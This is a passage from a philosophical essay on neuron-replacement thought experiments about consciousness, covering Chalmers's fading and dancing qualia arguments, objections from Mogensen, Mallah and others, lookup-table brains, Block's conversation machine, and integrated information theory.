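Chalmers could reply that we have observed that introspection is generally reliable, and that this doesn't depend on a definition of health. But all those observations involve living brains, so they are weak evidence about brains that are half silicon.

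Introspection may also be less reliable in ordinary people than Chalmers assumes. Some people say they constantly experience a wide, detailed visual field, along with sounds and the feeling of their shoes. Others say they experience only the few things they are attending to. If this is a real disagreement about what human experience is like, many healthy people are badly wrong about their own experience. That would make Joe less strange, though a defender of Chalmers could reply that those people might correct their mistake by paying closer attention, whereas Joe never could.

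Mogensen agrees that Chalmers needs better support for his assumptions about introspection. He wouldn't be surprised if someone found it, because something about Joe's situation is clearly bizarre.

### Vague boundaries

In his own objection, Mogensen accepts what Chalmers says about introspection. He relies on two other assumptions, which he considers plausible but controversial. One is that consciousness has vague boundaries. The other is that the brain activity behind an experience is holistic, meaning that its parts are conscious only as parts of the whole.

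Suppose that an experience is a particular brain-wide pattern of activity in living neurons, much as water is liquid H2O rather than any clear, drinkable liquid. Replacing the neurons doesn't alter the pattern, but it gradually becomes less clear whether it is still a pattern of brain activity. Mogensen compares this to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point, it is unclear whether there is still a bronze on the pedestal, though it is clear throughout that there isn't a bronze of anyone else.

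In the same way, the person at the start of the series definitely has the original vivid experience. In the middle, there is no definite answer to whether he has it, but he definitely has no other experience, such as a faded one. By the end, he definitely has no experience at all. Joe never has a dim experience, so he is not wrong about one. He may say he is definitely conscious when he is not definitely conscious, but Mogensen notes that we have no uncontroversial cases of this kind from which to learn how reliable people are in them.

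A small example shows how this is supposed to avoid a sudden loss. Suppose a brain has 100 neurons, and reasonable definitions of brain activity could require at least 31 living neurons, at least 32, and so on up to 70, which gives 40 acceptable definitions. According to supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness, a statement is true only if it is true on every acceptable definition. With 50 living neurons, the person is conscious on 20 of the 40 definitions, so it is neither true nor false that he is conscious. The statement that his experience stops when the number of living neurons falls from 50 to 49 is true on only one definition, and the same goes for every other possible stopping point. We therefore can't truly say of any particular neuron that replacing it ended his experience.

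However, the statement that experience stops at some neuron is true on all 40 definitions. For readers who find this unsatisfactory, or who think that vague words have sharp boundaries we can't discover, Mogensen defends sudden loss directly. He imagines writing a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks again and again, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no longer a sentence on the page. Similarly, the physical basis of an experience might weaken while what the experience represents stays vivid until the experience stops. Joe's experience would then represent the same bright uniforms as yours. People usually examine their experience by attending to what it represents, so it wouldn't be strange if Joe noticed no change.

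Many philosophers, including Chalmers, deny that consciousness can have borderline cases. Mogensen replies that a sharp line between conscious and unconscious creatures is hard to believe, because life evolved gradually from single cells to humans. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) lists sharp boundaries among ten features that may be essential to consciousness, and argues that neither introspection nor analysis of the concept can establish which of the ten are essential.

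Mogensen needs holism because the surgeon could replace all the visual neurons first. If each part of the brain produced its own share of experience, Joe would then have normal hearing and feeling but no visual experience, and he would be unaware of the loss. That would bring back the massive error Chalmers describes. If holism is true, the remaining living parts have no experience of their own. Joe has either the whole original experience or none, or there is no definite answer.

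This has an odd consequence for patients with brain damage. As Mogensen acknowledges, someone blinded by damage to the visual cortex is still conscious, because the remaining tissue forms a complete pattern that lacks visual information. But if perfect chips replace the damaged tissue, they become part of a mixed pattern, which may not count as brain activity. So it could be definite that a patient felt pain before the chips went in, unclear while they were working, and definite again once they were switched off, even though the neurons that process pain were untouched throughout.

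Rejecting holism doesn't necessarily save Chalmers's argument, and he accepts holism himself, with some caveats. One reason to reject holism is the theory that activity in the visual areas at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. But a person may be unable to report such local activity, so the theory suggests that even healthy people can have experiences they can't accurately judge.

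Mogensen's objection is to step 4. It applies even if the chips perform perfectly, because the experience is in doubt due to the change in material, and even perfect chips change the material.

### Dancing qualia

Even if experience doesn't fade, Robot's might differ from yours. Robot might see blue where you see red, and the systems in between might see intermediate colours. They wouldn't be as badly mistaken as Joe, because their experiences could still be vivid and could still differ wherever they reported a difference.

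To rule this out, Chalmers considers the stages at which 10%, 20%, 30% and so on of your brain is silicon. Ten unnoticeable changes couldn't take you from seeing red to seeing blue, so your experience must differ noticeably between at least two neighbouring stages. Suppose for simplicity that you are at one of these stages and see red, while Bill is at the next and sees blue. You and Bill differ only in one circuit, which makes up no more than a tenth of the brain and is neural in you and silicon in Bill.

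Surgeons now install a copy of Bill's silicon circuit in your head as a backup. Your own neural circuit and the backup receive the same inputs, but a switch determines which one affects the rest of your brain. Since real neurons are partly random, the surgeons would have to match the two circuits' states just before each flip.

Flipping the switch makes your brain work as Bill's does, so the apple on your desk should turn from red to blue. Flipping it back and forth should make the apple alternate between the two colours. But the switch doesn't change your functional organisation, so you don't react or even become distracted. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that you could pay full attention to such a striking change and not notice it.

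He adds that the molecules in a normal brain are always moving and changing. If a change of material can alter experience without altering function, the colours you experience might be dancing right now. We normally dismiss this idea because we think we would notice, but we can't assume that if colours can dance unnoticed.

Chalmers lists several gaps in the argument. The surgeons can't swap circuits that run at very different speeds, and they can't change a person's past, so experience might depend on speed or history. The argument also doesn't rule out very slight changes of colour, or changes at the edge of attention. He finds all these possibilities unattractive. In 1995, he thought the dancing qualia argument was stronger, but according to Mogensen, he now prefers the fading qualia argument.

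### A change that nobody experiences

Chalmers acknowledges that if the circuit were half of the brain, flipping the switch might create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change. In *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) raise a related problem for a switch that swaps only the visual cortex. They argue that Chalmers confuses a change of experience with an experience of change.

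They call the system with the living visual cortex CarboBob and the system with the silicon one SiliBob. The two share a body and the rest of the brain. When the switch connects SiliBob, the experience behind Bob's reports changes from red to blue. But for anyone to experience that change, SiliBob would have to be aware that the apple used to look red.

Van Heuveln and colleagues argue that SiliBob wouldn't notice a change in the apple's colour. People seem to recall how something looked using some of the same visual mechanisms they use to see. SiliBob's mechanisms are silicon, so he remembers the apple as blue and finds its colour unchanged. Van Heuveln and colleagues also imagine a switch that instantly replaces the whole brain with a silicon copy and destroys the original. The copy is physically the same as it would be if the original had never existed, so it has no reason to find the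 apple's colour new.

If they are right, nobody fails to notice a change in their present experience. SiliBob does have a false memory, though, because he remembers the apple as blue when it looked red a moment ago. This is less strange than Joe's mistake, but it makes Chalmers's worry about ordinary brains harder to dismiss, because if memories always change to match present experience, none of us could tell whether our colour experiences were switching back and forth.

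The objection is also weaker if a single experience takes time, because the surgeons could then flip the switch partway through it. Someone might see the colour change directly, as we seem to see movement, without comparing the apple with a memory. Van Heuveln and colleagues would presumably reply that SiliBob's physical state is the same as if he had been connected all along, so he can't be experiencing a change now.

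The objection undermines one of Chalmers's arguments for step 4, but it doesn't show that the step is false, and van Heuveln and colleagues take no position on whether it is. The objection applies to a perfect substitute, because with an imperfect one the rest of the brain might receive different signals after the flip, and Bob could notice. The objection doesn't affect the fading argument, since Joe is wrong about what he is experiencing now.

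### What the patient's report is worth

It might seem simpler to carry out the operation and ask the patient. Chalmers thinks the switch experiment is possible in principle, and he expects a report of constant red. He wouldn't call this proof, but he thinks it would be hard to dispute seriously.

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a similar procedure, the Chip Test, to find out whether silicon can support consciousness. Surgeons replace a person's brain one part at a time, and after each replacement the person checks whether any experience is missing. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, argue that the test has an "audience problem" because people whose doubts about silicon make them want the test should, for similar reasons, doubt its results.

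A skeptic who thinks an all-silicon brain might talk about experience without having any won't be convinced when it says it feels fine. But a patient whose brain is 99% silicon says the same thing for almost the same physical reasons, so she should be nearly as suspicious of him. It is hard to see how much of his brain must still be biological for her to trust his reports.

Suppose, to simplify, that one brain region detects whether you are thirsty by sending a signal to another and receiving one back. If a chip replaces the second region and returns the same signal the neurons would have, the first region registers thirst and you report it, whether or not you feel thirsty. Someone who thinks silicon can support experience will believe your report, but they held that view before the test.

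This objection removes one kind of evidence for step 4, but it doesn't show that step 4 is false. It is strongest when the substitute is perfect, because then the patient is bound to report no change. The test could still reveal a faulty chip. If the patient says that half of her visual field has gone, the chip is probably sending the wrong signals.

Schwitzgebel also argues, without relying on a patient's report, that consciousness doesn't depend on every detail of our biology. The observable universe contains about a trillion galaxies, so he thinks other sophisticated life probably exists. He also thinks it would be suspicious if only life on Earth were conscious. Alien biology is unlikely to match ours in every detail, so consciousness probably doesn't require all those details. As he acknowledges, this doesn't show that silicon could support consciousness, because all conscious life might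 share some feature that silicon lacks.

### Removing neurons without replacing them

Mallah, in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, also denies that unchanged reports imply unchanged experience. He accepts that the rest of the brain works as before, that the patient can't register any change, and that experience won't suddenly vanish, but denies that experience must therefore stay the same.

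His case begins with a surgeon who removes neurons without replacing them. By extraordinary luck, the remaining cells keep receiving exactly the signals that the missing ones would have sent, so their activity doesn't change. Eventually far too few neurons are left for colour vision or thought. Experience must have shrunk along the way, but the remaining tissue could never register the loss, because its activity was always normal.

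Mallah then fills the gaps with components that send the same signals but, by stipulation, add nothing to experience. The living tissue is in the same condition as before, so it has the same partial experience. The patient behaves like someone who has undergone Chalmers's operation.

Chalmers could reply that the first patient is a fragment of a brain without the original organisation, not a rational person with false beliefs. The new components complete that organisation, so according to Chalmers's principle they would restore the missing experience. Anyone who stipulates that they don't is assuming that the principle is false.

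That is a good reply if Mallah is trying to show that experience would shrink. But he claims only that this is a consistent possibility, so a change could have occurred even if nobody notices one. He objects to step 4, and his objection applies even if the substitutes are perfect, because he already accepts that they have the right effects on the remaining neurons.

Mallah, who doesn't oppose the idea of silicon minds, is defending computationalism, the view that the right computation gives rise to a mind, against Bishop's version of the replacement argument. In that version, each component works like one of Zuboff's impulse cartridges, and its fixed outputs are correct only for the inputs that actually arrive. As long as the expected inputs arrive, the living neurons receive the right signals and the patient notices nothing. If this is enough to preserve experience, a brain made entirely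 of recordings would have experience too. Computationalists can't accept that, because they think a system's computation also depends on what it would have done with other inputs.

Recordings don't pass step 1, because they wouldn't respond as the neuron would if its surroundings behaved differently. Chalmers can therefore exclude them, but he still has to explain why recordings couldn't preserve experience if chips could, when both send the living neurons the same signals. He could say that a patient full of recordings isn't rational, because an unexpected question would get the wrong answer. Whether the patient has experience would then depend partly on answers the patient never has to give. Mallah accepts this dependence and argues that even inactive parts have real physical dispositions. Unlike a recording, a lookup table has an entry for the unexpected question.

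## Whether a brain of lookup tables keeps the brain's organisation

Suppose surgeons have replaced every neuron with a lookup table, and each table has hardware at its edge that acts on its surroundings as the old neuron did. The patient behaves as before, even when asked unexpected questions. Chalmers's principle implies that her experience is also the same if the tables have the functional organisation her neurons had.

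A brain of lookup tables keeps the brain's organisation at the grain of single neurons. Each cell is replaced by one table, whose next state depends on its present state and on signals from other tables, just as the cell's did. That is all Chalmers's definition of organisation requires. A functionalist who accepts this grain can therefore say that the surgeons removed only structure inside the cells.

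Rafael Harth suggests a narrower test for theories of consciousness, in which the replacement components also work internally much as the originals did. He says a theory might have a serious problem if it implies that consciousness would fade even then. A lookup table does nothing internally that resembles a neuron's activity, so a theory could pass Harth's test and still imply that experience fades in a brain of lookup tables.

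### Why the neuron?

The definition doesn't specify that the parts must be neurons. The brain can also be divided into stretches of dendrite, which interact, since the effect of one synapse can depend on activity at neighbouring synapses. A table for the whole neuron has no parts that correspond to these stretches. Each stretch could have its own smaller table instead, but then the same question would arise about the parts of a stretch, and so on down to single channels.

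Chalmers requires the grain to be fine enough to determine behaviour. Taken literally, this condition allows us to describe the brain as one enormous component, because a single component with enough states would also determine behaviour. One enormous table could match that description, so the condition doesn't settle whether a brain of lookup tables keeps the brain's organisation.

Chalmers evidently doesn't want this result. According to Pelczar, all mainstream functionalists, including Chalmers, think that a person run by one giant table would have no mind. If they are right, a description with many parts must capture something other than behaviour that a description with one part misses.

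### Joining two tables

An example with two very simple cells, A and B, shows what is lost when their tables are merged. At each time step, A fires if either its outside line or B was active one step earlier. B fires if both A and its own outside line were active one step earlier. Only B's spikes leave the pair. A single spike on A's outside line makes A fire, then B, then A again, for as long as B's outside line stays active.

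Each cell needs a table with four rows, one for each combination of its two inputs, so the pair needs eight rows.

The makers now build one table to do both jobs. Its address has four binary digits, which record whether A has just fired, whether B has just fired, and whether each of the two outside lines is active. This gives 2^4 = 16 rows, and each row holds the next firing state of both cells. For example, if A has just fired, B hasn't, and only B's outside line is active, the entry is "A silent, B fires".

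No signal now travels from A to B, but the pair may still have the same organisation. If the register has one digit for A and another for B, each digit depends on the other and on the outside lines by the same rules as before. Chalmers imagines a similar case, in which a tiny person does the work of each neuron in a brain. These people take over one another's tasks until one does everything, using written records of each component's state. Chalmers thinks his arguments still suggest that the system has experiences, even if its organisation exists only among marks on paper.

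The makers can go further by using a register with a single element that has four voltage levels, assigned in an arbitrary order to the four combinations of firing states. The table still has 16 rows, and B's spikes still leave at the same times, but the register no longer divides into two parts with two states each. The pair loses its neural organisation at this step, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

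Finally, the makers can drop the firing states and use the history of the outside lines as the address. If both cells start silent, the inputs over ten steps determine whether B fires next, and there are 4^10 possible input histories. The device must store the past inputs in a buffer, but not whether A or B fired.

| Device | Rows | What represents A's firing |
|---|---|---|
| Two tables | 4 + 4 = 8 | A signal from one table to the other |
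| One table, register with two digits | 16 | One digit |
| One table, register with one four-level element | 16 | No separate part |
| One table of input histories, for ten steps | 1,048,576 | No separate part |

The makers can repeat this throughout the brain, joining the merged table to a third cell's table, then a fourth's. Each merger multiplies the number of joint states. Fifty cells with only two states each have 2^50 joint states, or about 10^15, so nobody could build more than the first stages. In principle, though, the process ends with one table that pairs every history of sensory input with an output to the muscles.

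Strictly speaking, the brain loses its neural organisation as soon as one pair has fully merged, because it then has one component too few. Chalmers's principle covers only systems with the same organisation, so it doesn't guarantee that experience stays the same after even one merger, though it is hard to believe that one merger would affect anyone's experience.

A defender could add that slightly different organisations have slightly different experiences. If the giant table at the end has no experience, experience presumably fades with each merger, while the person keeps describing it in the same words. This resembles the fading that Chalmers finds implausible during neuron replacement. He could reply that neuron replacement preserves all the mechanisms of a rational mind, whereas merging removes them. A half-merged person might then sound sincere without really holding mistaken beliefs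 about their experience. This reply assumes that belief, as well as experience, depends on internal structure.

A neuron's table can also be made by merging separate tables for stretches of dendrite. Someone who thinks that merging tables within a cell is harmless but merging them between cells destroys a mind therefore has to explain why the cell membrane is so important. The membrane is a physical boundary, but gap junctions and electric fields act across it, and much of the brain's computing happens inside neurons.

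### Block's conversation machine

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine like the one at the end of the merging series. It holds typed conversations of up to an hour. The number of conversations that can be typed in an hour is vast but finite, so programmers could in principle list all those in which the machine's side makes sense. They might choose what the machine says by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

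Suppose the interrogator types sentence A. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. In another version, the programmers store only one reply to each possible remark, which turns the list into a tree.

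Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers had already thought of that pun for that conversation. Block compares this to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so that he appears brilliant although the brilliant moves are theirs.

Block then extends the machine from typing to the whole body. He argues that a device that rounded off the signals reaching our senses finely enough would make no difference to our minds or behaviour. He also imagines Martians whose eyes send their brains a series of black and white dots, and says this wouldn't show they were unintelligent. If the senses deliver only finitely many patterns, only finitely many sequences of them can occur in a finite time. Programmers could in principle list a response to each sequence and install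 the list in a robot.

Block uses the machine to support what he calls psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. He claims only that the kind of processing in his machine isn't enough for intelligence. His view allows intelligent beings to process information differently from humans, and he thinks it would be chauvinist to deny that Martians were intelligent merely because their psychology worked differently. He admits he can't say exactly what "richness" the machine lacks, but suggests it may involve abstract principles of learning and problem solving.

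Block uses "intelligence" to mean something like thought or reason, so his argument is not directly about experience. Still, people are unlikely to believe that a machine can feel if it can't think.

### Why small tables are different

Block's conclusion doesn't apply to a brain with a separate table for each neuron. The makers recorded only when each cell fires and what it releases, so no row in any table contains a pun or a sentence. They could do this without knowing the patient's language. If she makes a pun, it comes from billions of lookups that affect one another through the brain's original pattern of connections, rather than from someone who thought of it in advance.

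Even if each table only retrieves stored answers, the whole brain may do more than that. Addition is a simple example. A table of all the sums of two ten-digit numbers would need 10^20 rows. But a table that adds two single digits and a carry needs only 200, and we can add any two ten-digit numbers by using it ten times. The small table doesn't contain the final sums. We get them by following a procedure, and the carries are intermediate results that the large table doesn't have.

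In the same way, if a brain solves problems through interactions among its neurons, a network of neuron tables solves them through the same interactions. The network may still lack something that experience needs, but Block's toaster doesn't show that anything is missing.

The conclusion that a single giant lookup table has a mind would extend to a brain of lookup tables more easily than the opposite conclusion would. If producing the right output for every input is enough for a mind, it doesn't matter whether the outputs come from one table or billions.

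### The case for a conscious table

Pelczar gives such a favourable verdict. In his version, a computer running a spreadsheet workbook replaces the brain and exchanges radio signals with the body. The computer finds the row of the open sheet whose first column matches the current pattern from the senses, and sends the output in the second column to the muscles. It then opens the sheet whose number is in the third column, so the sheet number works as a register.

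Pelczar begins with beliefs and other cognitive states. We ordinarily think of a belief as whatever typically causes certain behaviour, and he argues that the direct causes of our behaviour are the brain's input-output properties. Evolution also favoured brains mainly for how they made bodies behave, so the internal wiring mattered mainly through its effect on outputs. He concludes that to have a belief is to have the right input-output properties, which the workbook has.

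These facts also fit the view that beliefs are internal states that explain why the brain has those properties. Pelczar accepts that his opponents can say this, but thinks they have no good reason to require anything further inside.

The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson object that a giant lookup table is mostly static. Its makers wrote all the responses beforehand, so its earlier states don't cause its later ones in the right way. Pelczar replies that which sheet of the workbook is open does depend on earlier sheets and inputs. He imagines a demon who, before you were born, wrote down in a notebook every response your brain might give, and who now uses it to move your brain from each state to the next. Pelczar thinks you would still have all your beliefs. This is less obvious than he suggests, because someone who denies that the workbook thinks could also doubt that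 a brain thinks if the demon has to supply every change.

Others object that searching such a table is hopelessly inefficient. Pelczar answers that inefficient thought is still thought. Our own brains are probably less efficient than some possible brains, and this doesn't make us mindless. That seems right, although efficiency may still matter if it requires the kind of internal structure Block has in mind.

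For experience, Pelczar adapts Chalmers's dancing qualia argument. A man called Blocky has a workbook in place of his visual cortex and is otherwise physically just like you. A switch can exchange the workbook for your living cortex. Flipping the switch doesn't change the input-output properties of Blocky's brain, so on Pelczar's view it doesn't change his beliefs either, and by Chalmers's reasoning his experience must also stay the same. Pelczar applies the same reasoning to the other senses and concludes that a person run entirely by the workbook would have normal human experience.

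Blocky is a more persuasive case than the full workbook. Most of his brain is still alive and receives the same signals after the flip, so even a mainstream functionalist might agree that he has no new belief. A person run entirely by the workbook has no living brain, so the claim that she has beliefs depends on Pelczar's view of belief, which anyone who agrees with Block will reject.

### Integrated information theory

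Other critics hold that consciousness depends on a system's physical causal structure, so two systems that behave identically can differ in experience. The best-known view of this kind is neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the theory assigns a system a quantity called Φ, which measures how far the whole influences the parts while the parts keep their distinct functions. A system counts as conscious as a whole only if it doesn't divide into subsystems with a higher Φ.

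Φ is zero in a system without feedback, because when signals pass in one direction only, the whole generates no more information than its parts do separately. Cells A and B form a feedback loop, since each affects the other. The table of input histories has no such loop. Outside signals pass through a buffer and select an entry, which has no effect on what the device does later. The theory can therefore count the two devices as different even though B's spikes leave at the same times.

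Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch argue that a digital computer would feel nothing even if it simulated every neuron and synapse in a human brain. Each transistor depends on only a tiny part of the machine, so they expect the computer to divide into many small systems with low Φ, whatever program it runs.

Integrated information theory doesn't assign the same Φ to every brain of neuron tables, because the tables' contents don't determine how the hardware is connected. If each table is a separate device linked directly to others, the physical loops between the original neurons remain, but they disappear if one processor reads all the tables in turn from a shared memory. The first brain might therefore have a much higher Φ than the second, although the arrangement of hardware inside each table would also matter.

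Shanahan challenges the theory with a thought experiment in which tiny robots replace Tononi's neurons one by one. The robots only relay signals to and from an external computer, which does the calculations. The connections between replaced neurons also move into the computer. Shanahan includes this step because the theory requires physical feedback, which robots wired together like neurons might preserve.

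When the process is complete, Twin Tononi behaves exactly as Tononi would and still insists that he is conscious. Then someone shows him a scan of his head. He could refuse to believe the scan, deny that he is conscious, or give up his view that a digital brain can't be conscious. Shanahan dismisses the first response as unreasonable and thinks the second very unlikely, because Tononi regards his own consciousness as the one thing he knows for certain. So the twin would abandon his theory, and the original Tononi would have to say that the twin is wrong about himself.

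Tononi could accept this. If the twin has no experience, his change of mind is no better as evidence than anything else he says. It is harder to answer Shanahan's further point that people don't measure Φ before they claim to be conscious, and that the twin makes the same claim through an equivalent chain of causes. So it is unclear why Tononi's certainty should count as knowledge and the twin's as an error. Tononi could say that in his own brain, the feedback that raises Φ also helps to produce the claim. But the twin makes the same claim without that feedback, so we can't tell from the claim alone whether the feedback is there.

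Shanahan also imagines offering Tononi $10,000 to undergo torture while his brain is digital, with no memory of it after he switches back. According to the theory, he would feel nothing, but Shanahan doubts that anyone would accept the offer. Refusing it would show little about whether the theory is true, because someone 99% sure of the theory could still refuse because of the 1% chance of real agony.

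Shanahan's story moves the brain onto a computer, whereas Chalmers's series ends in a network of physical parts, one for each neuron. An ordinary computer uses a few processors and a shared memory instead. Harth raised this difference in reply to *A Logical Proof for the Emergence and Substrate Independence of Sentience*, an online post that uses neuron replacement to argue that experience comes from functional patterns. He wrote that a simulation takes different computational steps from a brain and only arrives at the same outputs, as a giant lookup table does, so anyone who thinks the simulation is conscious needs a further argument. Chalmers's single homunculus suggests one, because it keeps a record of each neuron's state, as a computer's memory does for each simulated neuron. Chalmers also says his arguments support some of the ambitions of artificial intelligence. Pelczar doesn't need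 this further argument, because he thinks a machine with the right inputs and outputs would have a mind whatever happened inside it.

### Equal outputs and different predictions

In 2019, Doerig and colleagues also raised an objection about the evidence for integrated information theory, which they called the unfolding argument. For any network with feedback, there is a network without feedback that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, at least over a limited time. The table of input histories does this for cells A and B. If the two networks give the same reports about experience, those reports can't confirm a theory that counts only one of them as conscious.

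Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel generalised the argument in *Falsification and Consciousness*. They separated the data a theory uses to predict an experience, such as activity inside the brain, from the data experimenters use to infer it, such as what the person says. Suppose we change the internal activity but not the report, and the theory then predicts an incompatible experience. The inference from the report stays the same, so at least one of the two predictions must conflict with that inference. Kleiner and Hoel concluded that if the two kinds of data are independent, either every such inference is wrong or the theory is already false. They thought this affected most current theories of consciousness.

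Ganesh (2021), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, replies that a change in internal data doesn't always change a theory's prediction. One example compares two tollbooth circuits with the same cycle of eight states, one with feedback and one without. At the same point in the cycle, the first circuit's memory contains 100 and the second's contains 111. A theory that depends on these digits or on the feedback may make different predictions for the two, but one that depends only on the position in the cycle makes the same prediction for both, so this substitution can't refute it.

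The objection also assumes that the substitute's reports are good evidence. A supporter of integrated information theory can deny this, as Tononi could with his twin. The objection then doesn't refute the theory, but its supporters can't use reports to test what it implies about such systems.

Ganesh's defence covers only theories that depend on the states of the system as a whole and on how one leads to another. Chalmers calls such a description a finite-state automaton, and contrasts it with a combinatorial-state automaton, which also specifies the states of the separate parts. His principle of organisational invariance uses the second kind. Tables A and B together have the same whole-system states as the merged table with the four-level register, and the two devices differ only in their parts. A theory that Ganesh's defence protects must therefore treat them alike, and the same reasoning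 applies to every later merger. So a functionalist who relies on this defence can't say that the giant table lacks a mind because it lacks the brain's parts. A functionalist who does say so faces the same objection as integrated information theory.
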